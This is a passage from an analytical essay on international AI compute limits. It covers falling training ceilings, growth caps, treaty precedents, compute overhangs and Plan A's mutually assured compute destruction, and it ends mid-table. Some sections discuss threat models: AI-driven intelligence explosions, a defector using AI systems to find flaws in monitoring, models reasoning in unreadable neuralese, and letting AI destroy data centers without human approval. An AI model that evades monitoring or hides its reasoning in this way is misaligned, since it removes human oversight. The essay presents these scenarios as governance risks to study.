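At threefold progress a year, the run would still exceed the MIRI ceiling but would be far below the others. At sixfold, it would be legal under every proposed ceiling and would fit in an ordinary server room. The result for 16-fold progress is hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt that catch-up progress could continue at that rate for four years. All three rows assume that better methods help small runs as much as large ones. If the gains depend on scale, matching Grok 4 would take more compute than the table shows. Access could also spread more slowly because some of the best methods are trade secrets. A developer whose methods are 61 times less efficient than the best would need several more years of threefold annual progress to catch up.

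Pilz and colleagues argue that the performance effect gives society some warning. The biggest spenders usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others follow as costs fall. In the meantime, the leaders can test their models, share what they find and help build defences. They might use a more capable model to detect cyberattacks carried out with weaker ones. This works less well where attack is easier than defence, as it may be with toxic agents.

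A fixed ceiling would shorten that warning, because competitors would catch up with the leaders and several might then reach a new capability at about the same time. If a cap instead let compute grow slightly faster than hardware improves, a few rich developers would probably still reach the capability first, but it would arrive sooner than under a fixed ceiling.

The warning was always incomplete, because some dangerous capabilities take little compute in the first place. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and colleagues note that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. No ceiling that governments are likely to adopt would restrict a model trained with so little compute.

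*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes two stages of the problem for general-purpose models. At first, developers in monitored data centers become able to train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, so governments have to lower it. Later, people can train such a model on small clusters that nobody monitors, and lowering the threshold no longer helps. The paper concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train one.

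## Lowering the ceiling as algorithms improve

If better algorithms let developers do more with the same training compute, governments can respond by lowering the ceiling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then led research at MIRI, proposed this in TIME on 29 March 2023, the day before Nardo published the growth cap. He had declined to sign a recent open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters, track every GPU sold and set a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train an AI system. They would then "move it downward over the coming years to compensate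 for more efficient training algorithms". He didn't specify a starting level for the ceiling or how fast it should fall.

### The rule and its arithmetic

Effective compute stays constant only if the limit falls each year by a, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency rises:

limit after t years = C_0 / a^t

The table starts from 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, and uses three of the rates that researchers have estimated.

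| Algorithmic progress (a) | Limit after 1 year (FLOP) | Limit after 2 years (FLOP) | Limit after 4 years (FLOP) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3×10^23 | 1.1×10^23 | 1.2×10^22 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.7×10^23 | 2.8×10^22 | 7.7×10^20 | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 6.3×10^22 | 3.9×10^21 | 1.5×10^19 | 1.7 years |

The limit could fall more slowly if new methods help less in small runs than in large ones, because lowering the limit would reduce the gains. In the earlier example of scale-dependent progress, the yearly efficiency gain a equals 1.9·g^0.28, which is 1.9-fold at constant compute. If that relationship also holds when compute shrinks, effective compute stays constant when g is about 0.61. The limit then falls by 39% a year instead of 67% and takes about nine years to reach 10^22 FLOP. A regulator would therefore need to measure progress in runs near the limit, because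 using a rate from the largest models could lead it to lower the limit too fast.

### Finding ever smaller clusters

The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The exemption is tolerable at first because, at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, these chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Once the ceiling has fallen to 10^22 FLOP, the owner of an exempt cluster could exceed it after 7.3 days.

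To keep the two-year margin, governments would have to shrink the exemption as fast as they lower the ceiling. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the exemption would fall from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. If they improve sixfold a year, it would take about 19 months. After that, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

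Inspectors would also have more runs to approve. If the threshold for approval stayed a hundred times below the ceiling, it would fall to 10^20 FLOP when the ceiling fell to 10^22. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^20 FLOP in less than two hours, so American and Chinese inspectors would have to visit very many small projects.

Yudkowsky wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. That threat might deter the owner of a large and visible site, but it is useless against a few computers in an office building. As the ceiling falls, enforcing it eventually depends on searches, sales records and informants.

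A higher starting level postpones the problem. From 10^27 FLOP, the limit would take about ten and a half years to reach 10^22 if algorithms improved threefold a year, or just over six years if they improved sixfold. It would also allow a thousand times more effective compute throughout. Governments confident that models at that level are safe could accept that to gain the extra years, but the MIRI drafters are not confident that they are.

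### The ratchet inside the growth cap

Nardo's growth cap also tightens as algorithms improve. If a major innovation cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of r, Nardo multiplies the compute count for every model trained with it by r. The limit of 58% growth a year applies to this adjusted count.

If p is the permitted yearly growth in effective compute, the limit on actual operations is

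C_0·(p/a)^t

If p is 1.58 and a is 3, then p/a is about 0.53, so developers who use the newest methods must cut their training compute by about 47% a year.

| Design | Permitted growth in effective compute (p) | Change in raw limit each year, a = 3 | Change in raw limit each year, a = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's ratchet | 1 | −67% | −83% |
| Nardo's cap, fully adjusted | 1.58 | −47% | −74% |
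| Fixed ceiling | a | none | none |
| Growth cap without adjustment | 1.58 × a | +58% | +58% |

Yudkowsky's ratchet and Nardo's adjusted growth cap both limit the growth of effective compute. The ratchet holds it level, while the cap lets it rise by 58% a year. A fixed ceiling is looser than either if algorithms improve threefold a year, because it lets effective compute triple annually.

The adjustment makes Nardo's proposal much stricter than its published yearly limits suggest. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2022, a developer using the best methods could have used only about 8×10^22 FLOP at the start of 2026, a thirteenth of the MIRI ceiling. A model as capable as GPT-4 would still become lawful in August 2028, but by then training it would take about 1.5×10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in 11 days, so Nardo's cap would have the same enforcement problem as Yudkowsky's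 ratchet, but a few years later.

A falling ceiling binds every developer equally, whereas Nardo's adjustment applies only to models trained with the new method. A developer using 2022 methods would still have its compute counted as it was in 2022. This is fairer to developers using older methods, but someone has to decide which innovations are major and assign a multiplier to each. Ten improvements of 20% each might all be judged minor and left out, though together they would raise efficiency about sixfold.

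### Who would change the number

Under the MIRI draft, a Coalition Technical Body would track progress and propose changes. It could test any model trained under the agreement's limits to see what developers can now achieve with a given amount of compute. It would also watch for better ways of using old models, such as new prompting methods, since these can raise capability without further training.

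This body's Director-General could lower the ceiling immediately if waiting would create a security risk, and could change the size of exempt clusters and the boundaries of restricted research on the same grounds. An emergency change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they improve by only about 9% in thirty days, so the emergency power matters mainly for sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of ordinary progress at once. After a jump of that size, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 1.4×10^23 FLOP to have the same effect.

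The draft's veto is meant to protect the limits against pressure to relax them, and it does this well. But it also makes the ceiling hard to lower, because the ceiling stays where it is when the two governments disagree. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, each year of deadlock triples the effective compute that developers may use. The draft schedules review conferences every three years, which is much too rare to correct this, since efficiency would rise 27-fold between them. Governments could avoid the problem by agreeing at the start on a schedule of reductions that would take effect unless both voted to stop them.

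The European Union has a simpler procedure. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, the European Commission can update the AI Act's compute thresholds through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't need full approval by the Parliament. The Commission can move quickly partly because less is at stake. If it lowers the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, more developers have to test and report on their models, but nobody has to stop training. Legislators would probably want more control over an official who could make a training run illegal.

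Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the ceiling using a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed, the panel would lower the ceiling to match. They reject such tests as the main trigger for a pause because no test covers every danger, but to adjust a ceiling, the tests only have to show how much compute a known level of performance takes. The panel would still need a large safety margin because current tests are imprecise.

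### The Montreal Protocol as a precedent

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that states can agree in advance to tighten a limit without ratifying a new treaty. The original text (FCDO, 1990) capped each country's use and production of chlorofluorocarbons at 50% of 1986 levels from July 1998, with no deeper cut scheduled. Talbot explains in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that the treaty needed changes almost immediately, because data released after the signing confirmed that these chemicals were destroying ozone. The drafters had expected to learn more and had provided for regular reassessment.

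In London in 1990, the parties moved the 50% cap forward to 1995 and added cuts to 15% in 1997 and zero in 2000. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Annex I* (1990) also commits them to a review in 1992 aimed at speeding up the cuts. A schedule of cuts with a set date for reviewing it would also suit a compute ceiling.

Under the treaty's main control provisions, UNEP's *Article 2*, parties must try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, as long as that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. An earlier version of the rule from UNEP also required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of total consumption. If a compute treaty weighted votes by AI chips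 in the same way, a country with more than half the world's chips could block any change alone. The United States and China are unlikely to accept a rule that lets other countries outvote them, so the MIRI draft gives each a veto.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust each chemical's ozone-depleting potential, a figure for how much damage it does, by the same procedure they use to adjust the limits. Nardo's multipliers for new training methods would work similarly. Adding a new chemical to the protocol requires a separate, more formal process. A compute treaty could likewise have a quick procedure for changing numbers and a slower one for extending the treaty to inference or to a new kind of AI.

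The protocol's timetable would be too slow for AI. Proposals must circulate at least six months before the meeting that votes on them. The parties adopted one set of changes on 7 December 1995, and most of them took effect on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). On the same schedule, a change to a compute ceiling would take at least 14 months from proposal to effect. In that time, efficiency would rise 3.6-fold at the slowest rate in the ratchet table and eightfold if it grew sixfold a year. The parties would therefore have to base each new limit on the algorithms they expected to exist when it took effect.

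Ozone regulators also had an easier quantity to control. A tonne of a given CFC does about the same damage whenever a factory releases it, and regulators could eventually cut CFCs to zero. A compute limit has to keep falling as long as algorithms improve, and a limit of zero would ban all AI training.

### Errors and delays in measurement

One objection to the ratchet is that nobody knows *a*, the factor by which algorithms improve each year, precisely. Published estimates range from about 2 to more than 16. If the limit falls threefold a year while algorithms improve sixfold, permitted effective compute doubles every year and is 16 times higher after four years. If algorithms improve only 2.1-fold, the same schedule cuts permitted effective compute by 30% a year, and after four years developers have about a quarter of what the drafters meant to allow.

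Lowering the ceiling late does less damage than misjudging the rate of algorithmic progress. If a regulator measures progress correctly but always acts a year late, permitted effective compute is too high by a constant factor *a*, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The regulator can offset that by dividing the initial ceiling by *a*. An error in the rate compounds every year until somebody notices it. Regular testing is therefore more valuable than a perfect initial estimate, and the schedule should be easy to correct in both directions.

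Tests can only measure methods that developers reveal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects the techniques approved for declared runs under its draft agreement to be ones that existed before the agreement. A developer with a secret new method would have good reason to keep it out of any run that inspectors could see. The technical body would then measure slow progress in declared runs while the state of the art advanced elsewhere.

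### Retraining and publication

A falling limit also prevents developers from repeating work that was lawful when they first did it. A model trained with 9×10^23 FLOP would comply with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient over the next year, the ceiling would fall to 3.3×10^23 FLOP, and the developer could not train the same model again from the beginning. It might have good reasons to do so, such as removing private data, correcting a fault introduced early in training or checking a scientific result.

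The developer could use newer methods to train an equally capable model under the lower limit, but only if it has access to those methods and is allowed to use them. If the approved list contained only older techniques, the developer could neither repeat the original run nor replace it with a more efficient one. A government that enforces such a list well has less need to lower the ceiling, and doing both would reduce the capability of new models over time. Nardo's version avoids the problem because a model retrained with its original methods keeps its original count. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could grant exceptions for activities it considered safe, and people could keep using the old model even without an exception.

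Lowering the ceiling as algorithms improve also discourages developers from publishing better methods. Suppose a company finds a way to halve the compute needed for a given result. If it keeps the method secret, its effective compute doubles while everyone else's stays the same. If it publishes, the regulator halves the limit and the company loses that gain. A university team that can't yet use the method can then do less than before. Companies already have commercial reasons for secrecy, but under a fixed ceiling, publishing doesn't reduce what they can do.

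Secrecy would also make reductions in the ceiling less accurate, because researchers estimate algorithmic progress largely from published models. A regulator could delay each reduction to reward the inventor, or require developers to disclose their methods in confidence before a large training run, as the MIRI draft does. The MIRI draft is meant to stop most research on improving algorithms, so less publication would not be a drawback by its standards.

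### Restricting algorithmic research

If lowering the ceiling would eventually require searching for ordinary computers, the alternative is to slow the algorithmic progress that forces the ceiling down. Even a partly effective ban on algorithmic research could gain a lot of time. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the ceiling falls from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in 4.2 years. If restrictions slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, the same fall would take 11 years, and at 1.2-fold it would take 25.

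Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting AI research. As algorithms steadily improve, ever smaller clusters become dangerous. A sudden breakthrough could have the same effect with little warning. Someone could also develop a different kind of AI that needs far less compute than current AI, and a ceiling on training would offer little protection against it. They call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no other way to prevent superintelligence.

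The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on methods for training across scattered sites, better chip designs and advances in chip manufacturing. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as either banned or controlled, and governments would monitor the controlled ones. States could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

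To enforce the ban, governments would have to watch people as well as chips, since Barnett's finding that many past innovations needed little compute suggests that limits on hardware would not be enough. The draft provides for interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment, and American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which seems a manageable number to monitor, but that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects but concede that a few researchers with common hardware could escape attention.

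The restrictions would have considerable drawbacks. The drafters hope for negligible harm outside AI but admit that the restrictions may have to be broad within it. A ban on more efficient chips would leave data centers using more electricity than necessary, even for harmless work. The drafters also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but they consider a race to superintelligence a greater threat to freedom.

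American courts might also object. The drafters' main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. It remains unsettled whether this is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A voluntary precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to guidelines that ruled out some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. AI companies would have to give up much more than those biologists did, since better algorithms are a large part of what they compete on.

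### How long a falling ceiling can last

Scher and colleagues do not consider capped training a stable end state. They accept that the agreement may fail before anyone knows how to build superintelligence safely. A country could stay outside it, or a member could run a secret project. Leaders who suspected such a project might have to choose between letting it continue and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place would let a country that broke the agreement move quickly.

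Withdrawal is another weakness. A state could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. A large power that decided to leave might keep its chips, and the remaining members would then have to decide whether to use force.

The speed at which the ceiling must fall limits how long the ratchet can last more than any of these political risks do. Yudkowsky wrote that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least 30 years. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year for 30 years, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 5×10^9, which an ordinary laptop can perform in a small fraction of a second. Progress would probably slow long before then, but it would have to average no more than 17%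 a year to keep the ceiling above 10^22 FLOP for 30 years. The lowest of the published estimates is 110% a year.

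## Compute that builds up while a limit holds

A limit on training runs still lets developers buy as many chips as they like. If they keep buying, they accumulate more computing power than they can lawfully use to train a single model. Researchers call the excess capacity an overhang. The term also covers training methods that developers have found but can't yet use at full scale.

Some critics argue that an overhang would make a compute limit dangerous. Their argument has four premises: chips keep accumulating while the limit holds, the limit eventually ends or somebody breaks it, developers can then use the extra chips at once, and a sudden jump in capability is more dangerous than the same gain spread over several years.

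### The size of the jump

Suppose the hardware available for the largest run grows by a factor of k each year and the limit grows by a factor of g. If the limit starts at the largest run the hardware can perform and ends after t years, the largest possible run jumps by a factor of

(k/g)^t

The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so the table sets k at 2.5.

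| Limit | g | Jump after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratchet falling threefold a year | 0.33 | 7.5x | 56x | 3,200x | 10 million x |
| Fixed ceiling | 1 | 2.5x | 6.3x | 39x | 1,500x |
| Growth cap of 0.2 OOM a year | 1.58 | 1.6x | 2.5x | 6.2x | 38x |
| Growth cap of 0.3 OOM a year | 2 | 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.4x | 6.0x |

Hardware grows by 0.4 OOM a year, and a growth cap of 0.2 OOM a year lets developers use half of that growth. The cap therefore takes eight years to build up the overhang that a fixed ceiling builds up in four. After four years, ending the ceiling permits a 39-fold jump in training compute, while ending the cap permits about a sixfold one.

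After the limit ends, the largest training run in year four is the same size under every rule. The jump is smaller under the growth cap only because developers made the rest of the increase during the four years.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times the effective compute lets a model complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. By that estimate, the ceiling's 39-fold jump would make the tasks about five times as long, and the cap's sixfold jump would slightly more than double their length. If task length doubles every four to seven months, as in recent data, the ceiling's jump equals 10 to 17 months of ordinary progress and the cap's equals five to eight.

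Methods that work better in larger runs would add to the jump. In the earlier example of scale-dependent progress, efficiency is proportional to compute to the power of 0.28, so a 39-fold jump in compute becomes a 110-fold jump in effective compute, and a sixfold jump becomes tenfold.

Comparing a new model with existing models is a better guide to how much new danger a jump in training compute would bring than comparing it with the ceiling. The MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. After four years, the largest possible run could be about 20,000 times the ceiling, which makes the overhang seem much larger than it would under a ceiling near the frontier. But people would still have Grok 4, and the first new model would use about 39 times its training compute.

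### Whether companies would keep buying chips

The 2.5-fold growth rate comes from years without any limit. In *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay for AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman points out that progress in AI increases investment in it, because better models earn revenue and the promise of further improvement attracts money and researchers. A ceiling would weaken these incentives. If companies kept their spending constant while computing power per dollar doubled every two years, hardware would grow only 1.4-fold a year. Ending a four-year ceiling would then permit a fourfold jump. A growth cap of 0.2 OOM (about 1.6-fold) a year would leave no overhang, since the limit would rise faster than the hardware.

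Companies could still use new chips for experiments and for serving customers. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts essay estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train but can run on about eight. By that estimate, a company could run more than a thousand copies of the finished model on its training cluster, and with enough customers it could keep expanding without training a larger model.

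Nobody knows how much investment depends on the prospect of larger models. In an online discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one participant guessed that news of the plan would cause a stock market crash 30 to 50% as large as news that governments were destroying the chip industry, because investors would doubt that the initial pause would ever end. Another replied that investors would also see a good chance of it ending soon. Both are guesses, but if the first is even roughly right, a hard stop would cut chip purchases considerably.

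Companies would have a reason to stock up on chips if they expected the ceiling to expire in four years, but not if they expected it to last indefinitely. A participant in the same discussion estimated that chips last about five years, so a company that stopped buying them would gradually lose its overhang.

A growth cap would probably discourage investment in hardware less than a ceiling would, which narrows the difference between the jumps in training compute that could follow when each limit ends. If hardware grew 1.8-fold a year under a ceiling and 2.5-fold a year under a cap, ending the limit after four years would allow a jump of about tenfold from the ceiling and sixfold from the cap.

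### How the limit might end

An overhang does no harm while the limit holds. Stein-Perlman therefore asks whether developers could evade the limit and whether it might end suddenly. A law could expire, or a court could strike it down. A government could repeal it because attitudes to AI had changed or a rival country had made an alarming advance. American policy can change quickly. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 less than 15 months after it was issued.

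Evasion gets easier as hardware accumulates. In the example, a run at the ceiling takes all of the largest cluster at the start but only 2.6% of it four years later, compared with 16% for a run at the limit under the growth cap. Unless monitoring improved in the meantime, a developer could more easily hide an unlawful run among its ordinary work under the ceiling.

Governments could avoid the jump by raising the limit gradually. Stein-Perlman recommends either a gradually rising ceiling or safety audits of training runs, rather than a ceiling that simply expires. The rise would have to be slow. If a four-year ceiling were followed by a limit growing fivefold a year, the recent growth rate of compute in the largest runs, the limit would need more than five years to catch up with hardware that kept growing 2.5-fold a year throughout. A government that abandoned its ceiling in alarm at a rival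 would be unlikely to wait that long. A growth cap would make the resulting jump smaller, because developers would already have used half of the extra hardware growth, measured in orders of magnitude, before the alarm.

### How fast developers could catch up

After a pause, progress could jump to where it would have been without one, or it could resume at its old rate and stay years behind. Stein-Perlman expects something in between but doesn't know where. A good historical parallel would be a technology with an input like training compute that grew for years until an outside force stopped that growth, and he doubts there is one.

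One reason to expect only partial catch-up is that developers learn from each increase in scale. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. A growth cap lets developers practice on a somewhat larger model every year, but a fixed ceiling does not. Suppose developers under the ceiling could effectively use only half of their overhang, measured in orders of magnitude, while those under the growth cap could use all of theirs. Both groups would then make a jump of about sixfold.

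The hardware might not be ready for a large training run either. Such a run needs fast connections between chips, and chips that serve customers can be in many separate buildings. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that Plan A would involve building two kinds of data center, and that the kind for customers would have so little bandwidth between chips that training there would be extremely inefficient. A government could attach the same requirement to a fixed ceiling. An owner who decided to break the rules would first have to rewire the site, which would take time and might attract attention.

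Even a developer with everything ready would still need time to complete the training run. A run 39 times larger on a cluster 39 times faster takes as long as before, typically several months. That is enough time for other governments to react if they know about the run, but too little for most safety research.

### Whether a jump is worse than a steady climb

If developers catch up completely, they reach the level they would have reached without a limit. The world will have had four years with less capable AI, followed by an abrupt return to the trend. The limit does net harm only if the damage from that abrupt return outweighs the benefit of the four years.

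Stein-Perlman gives several reasons why it might. Stronger models can help with safety research, and people learn to cope with AI partly by living with it. Like AI Futures Project, he thinks time is most valuable shortly before the dangerous systems arrive, and a jump could skip that period. Calero also wants a slowdown to take the world gradually through this critical range of capabilities.

These arguments support a growth cap most strongly if the critical range lies just above today's models, because developers would then pass through it in small steps. If the range begins at ten times today's training compute, a cap of 0.2 OOM a year would keep developers below it for five years, so they would not reach it during a four-year limit under either rule. If the limit then ended suddenly, developers who had been under a growth cap could still jump into the range, but they would start closer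 to it and have more experience with large models than they would after a fixed ceiling.

AI Impacts calls the general claim that slowing AI creates an overhang "far too strong". A policy that makes compute more expensive or slows the spread of ideas doesn't necessarily leave anything unused. An overhang arises when governments restrict one input to AI progress while another keeps accumulating.

### Dry tinder in Plan A

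From about 2030, Plan A would hold back progress in algorithms but deliberately let compute accumulate. Tom Davidson criticised this in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* in July 2026, comparing the plan to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

A software-driven intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. These systems need compute to run and to do experiments, so more chips would let them work faster. In Plan A, the world's stock of compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year after that. Davidson calculates that the stock is about 100 times larger by the start of 2033 and about 10,000 times larger by 2040.

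He says AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Kokotajlo put it at about three times on Lawfare. If each tenfold increase multiplies the speed by m, growth of n orders of magnitude multiplies it by m^n. The table applies both estimates to an explosion that would have taken a year with the compute of 2030.

| Deal collapses in | Growth in compute | Duration if m = 3 | Duration if m = 5 |
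|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100x | 41 days | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000x | 4.5 days | 14 hours |

The shortest durations are hard to believe because some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available, and researchers often need the result of one before they can design the next. If a year-long explosion included 30 days of such steps, extra chips could not shorten it below 30 days. With m at 5, it would take about 43 days in 2033 and 31 days in 2040, which would still leave other countries weeks to respond.

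Davidson also describes an overhang of methods. Plan A allows companies to research new algorithms as long as they publish them, and the participating governments decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods almost immediately. Meanwhile, more companies and countries would acquire enough compute to start an explosion of their own. Each would be tempted to move first, knowing that a rival might gain a decisive lead within days.

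How much this counts against Plan A depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Davidson notes that if someone thinks an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster adds little risk. But Plan A could cause the explosion it is meant to avoid, which matters more to someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion.

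A simple inequality makes the disagreement explicit. Let r be the risk of catastrophe with no deal, s the risk if the deal holds, u the risk if it collapses and q the chance of collapse. The deal reduces the total risk if

q < (r − s) / (u − s)

Suppose s is 5%. A pessimist who puts r at 90% and u at 99% should favour the deal unless the chance of collapse exceeds 90%. An optimist who puts r at 10% and u at 40% should oppose it if the chance of collapse exceeds 14%. The figures are only illustrative, but two people who agree about the overhang could reach opposite conclusions in this way.

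The value of u in the inequality is also open to dispute. A faster explosion would not necessarily be riskier, because during the deal people would learn more about how to make AI systems do what they intend, and that knowledge might matter more than speed when the deal collapsed. The people and AI systems involved could also choose to slow the explosion down, though in a race between hostile governments they would be under heavy pressure not to.

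### Destroying the new data centers

AI Futures Project's main answer to the overhang is mutually assured compute destruction. If the agreement failed, the parties would destroy the data centers built under it, leaving each country with roughly the compute it had at the start. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this fail-safe would make Plan A less risky but is not essential to it. He thinks countries afraid of each other's AI might fire missiles at data centers anyway, which could start a world war, and he wants to give them a less violent way to destroy the data centers.

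Each new data center would have kill switches that both the United States and China could use. In Davidson's account, American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. In case someone sabotaged these controls, the United States would build its data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. Kokotajlo expects the owners to wreck their chips rather than let the rival take them.

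Verification should be affordable. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of another interview with Kokotajlo, estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that verification would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Finding sites for the data centers may be harder. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Kyle Corbitt, who doubts that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centers in Canada. Mowshowitz thinks this would be manageable if it made economic sense.

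Davidson sees three difficulties. Governments would have to detect a violation within days or even hours. A violator could copy its model and best methods to a safe place just before losing its data centers, then start the next race with a lead. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises a related objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for states to deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. The threat works only if states can observe their rivals' progress, which the article argues is harder than the proposal assumes. Observation would be easier under Plan A because foreign inspectors would already be inside the training sites.

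Destruction would also have to be fast, because a country planning to break the deal could disable the kill switches in advance and fly in troops to defend its sites. A third major power would complicate matters further. If Europe caught up and put some data centers within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could destroy them all without relying on the other.

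Davidson worries most about whether governments would go through with destroying data centers. Under nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. By the same logic, China would leave American data centers alone for fear of losing its own, even after the United States had broken the deal. Destroying data centers would also fail to make the race even, because Plan A lets countries store the chips they owned before the deal, and 80% of these would be American and 8% Chinese. China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

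The parties would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centers, because a country that kept its factories and robots could rebuild quickly. By then, those factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that governments could let reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would remove the hesitation but also the chance to correct a false alarm, which would do enormous damage.

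Putting the data centers abroad answers part of this objection. In a crisis, China would want to move against the American data centers in Mongolia anyway, and it could expect the United States to do the same to the Chinese ones in Canada. China would therefore not have to decide to sacrifice its own data centers. This answer fails if the owner doesn't destroy its chips in time, because the rival then captures them and gains the overhang. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, says the plan contains no decision procedures, although somebody would have to judge whether a disputed violation justified destroying much of the economy.

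Even a perfectly executed plan would not return the world to its 2030 state. The new chips would be gone, but everyone would still have the published algorithms, including the forbidden ones. Davidson also worries that China would end up much closer to the frontier in methods and chipmaking than it is now.

### Restricting chips and letting algorithms advance

The reverse design doesn't require destroying anything. Governments would ban new data centers and chip factories, and AI would improve slowly through better software. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion calls a version of this Plan A*. A shortage of compute would slow algorithmic research, and the participant thinks that in many cases this alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

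Another participant would go further and have governments dismantle the supply chain by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the specialised machines that print the finest circuits. If the agreement later collapsed, rebuilding would take an estimated 10 to 20 years. This participant trusts governments to control physical objects but not ideas, and expects that regulators judging each new algorithm would face endless disputes and delays and would slow progress by at most a factor of two.

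AI Futures Project replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but that secret projects would then be a bigger threat. Astral Codex Ten gives an estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If there are about 20 million chips, some 300,000 would remain hidden. Those would be 0.006% of the 5 billion chips that the United States alone may have in 2032 under Plan A, before adjusting for differences in speed. They would be 1.5% of the world's total if supply froze at today's level, and 13% if governments also destroyed 90% of the chips they knew about.

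A hidden project would also benefit from better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after four years the 300,000 chips could do what 24 million could do at the start. The participant who wants to dismantle the supply chain thinks there is an over 70% chance that spies would find such a project, and expects its chips to wear out without replacements. The project would also lack the robots and factories to turn a lead in AI into military power.

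According to Davidson, the main drawback of the reverse design is the kind of AI it would produce. Developers with plenty of compute can build large models that write out their reasoning in words people can check, but if compute is scarce, they might turn to smaller models that reason in neuralese, strings of internal numbers that people can't read. Governments could reduce leaks to secret projects by favouring methods that work only at large scale, or by designing approved software to run badly on other hardware.

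He isn't sure which design is safer but would start by restricting chips, because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments that later wanted more compute could build it, though this would take a while, whereas reversing a vast build-up would mean destroying valuable property. AI Futures Project prefers to let compute grow. It also thinks that making companies publish their methods would have the benefit of slowing algorithmic research, because companies would gain less from each discovery.

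### What would be ready for a defector

The table compares how much compute a country or company could use after four years if it broke its commitments. It assumes that hardware grows 2.5-fold a year (Plan A's growth rate in the early 2030s) under the limits on training runs, and does not grow at all under the supply limit.

| Design | World compute relative to the start | Methods ready but unused |
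|---|---|---|
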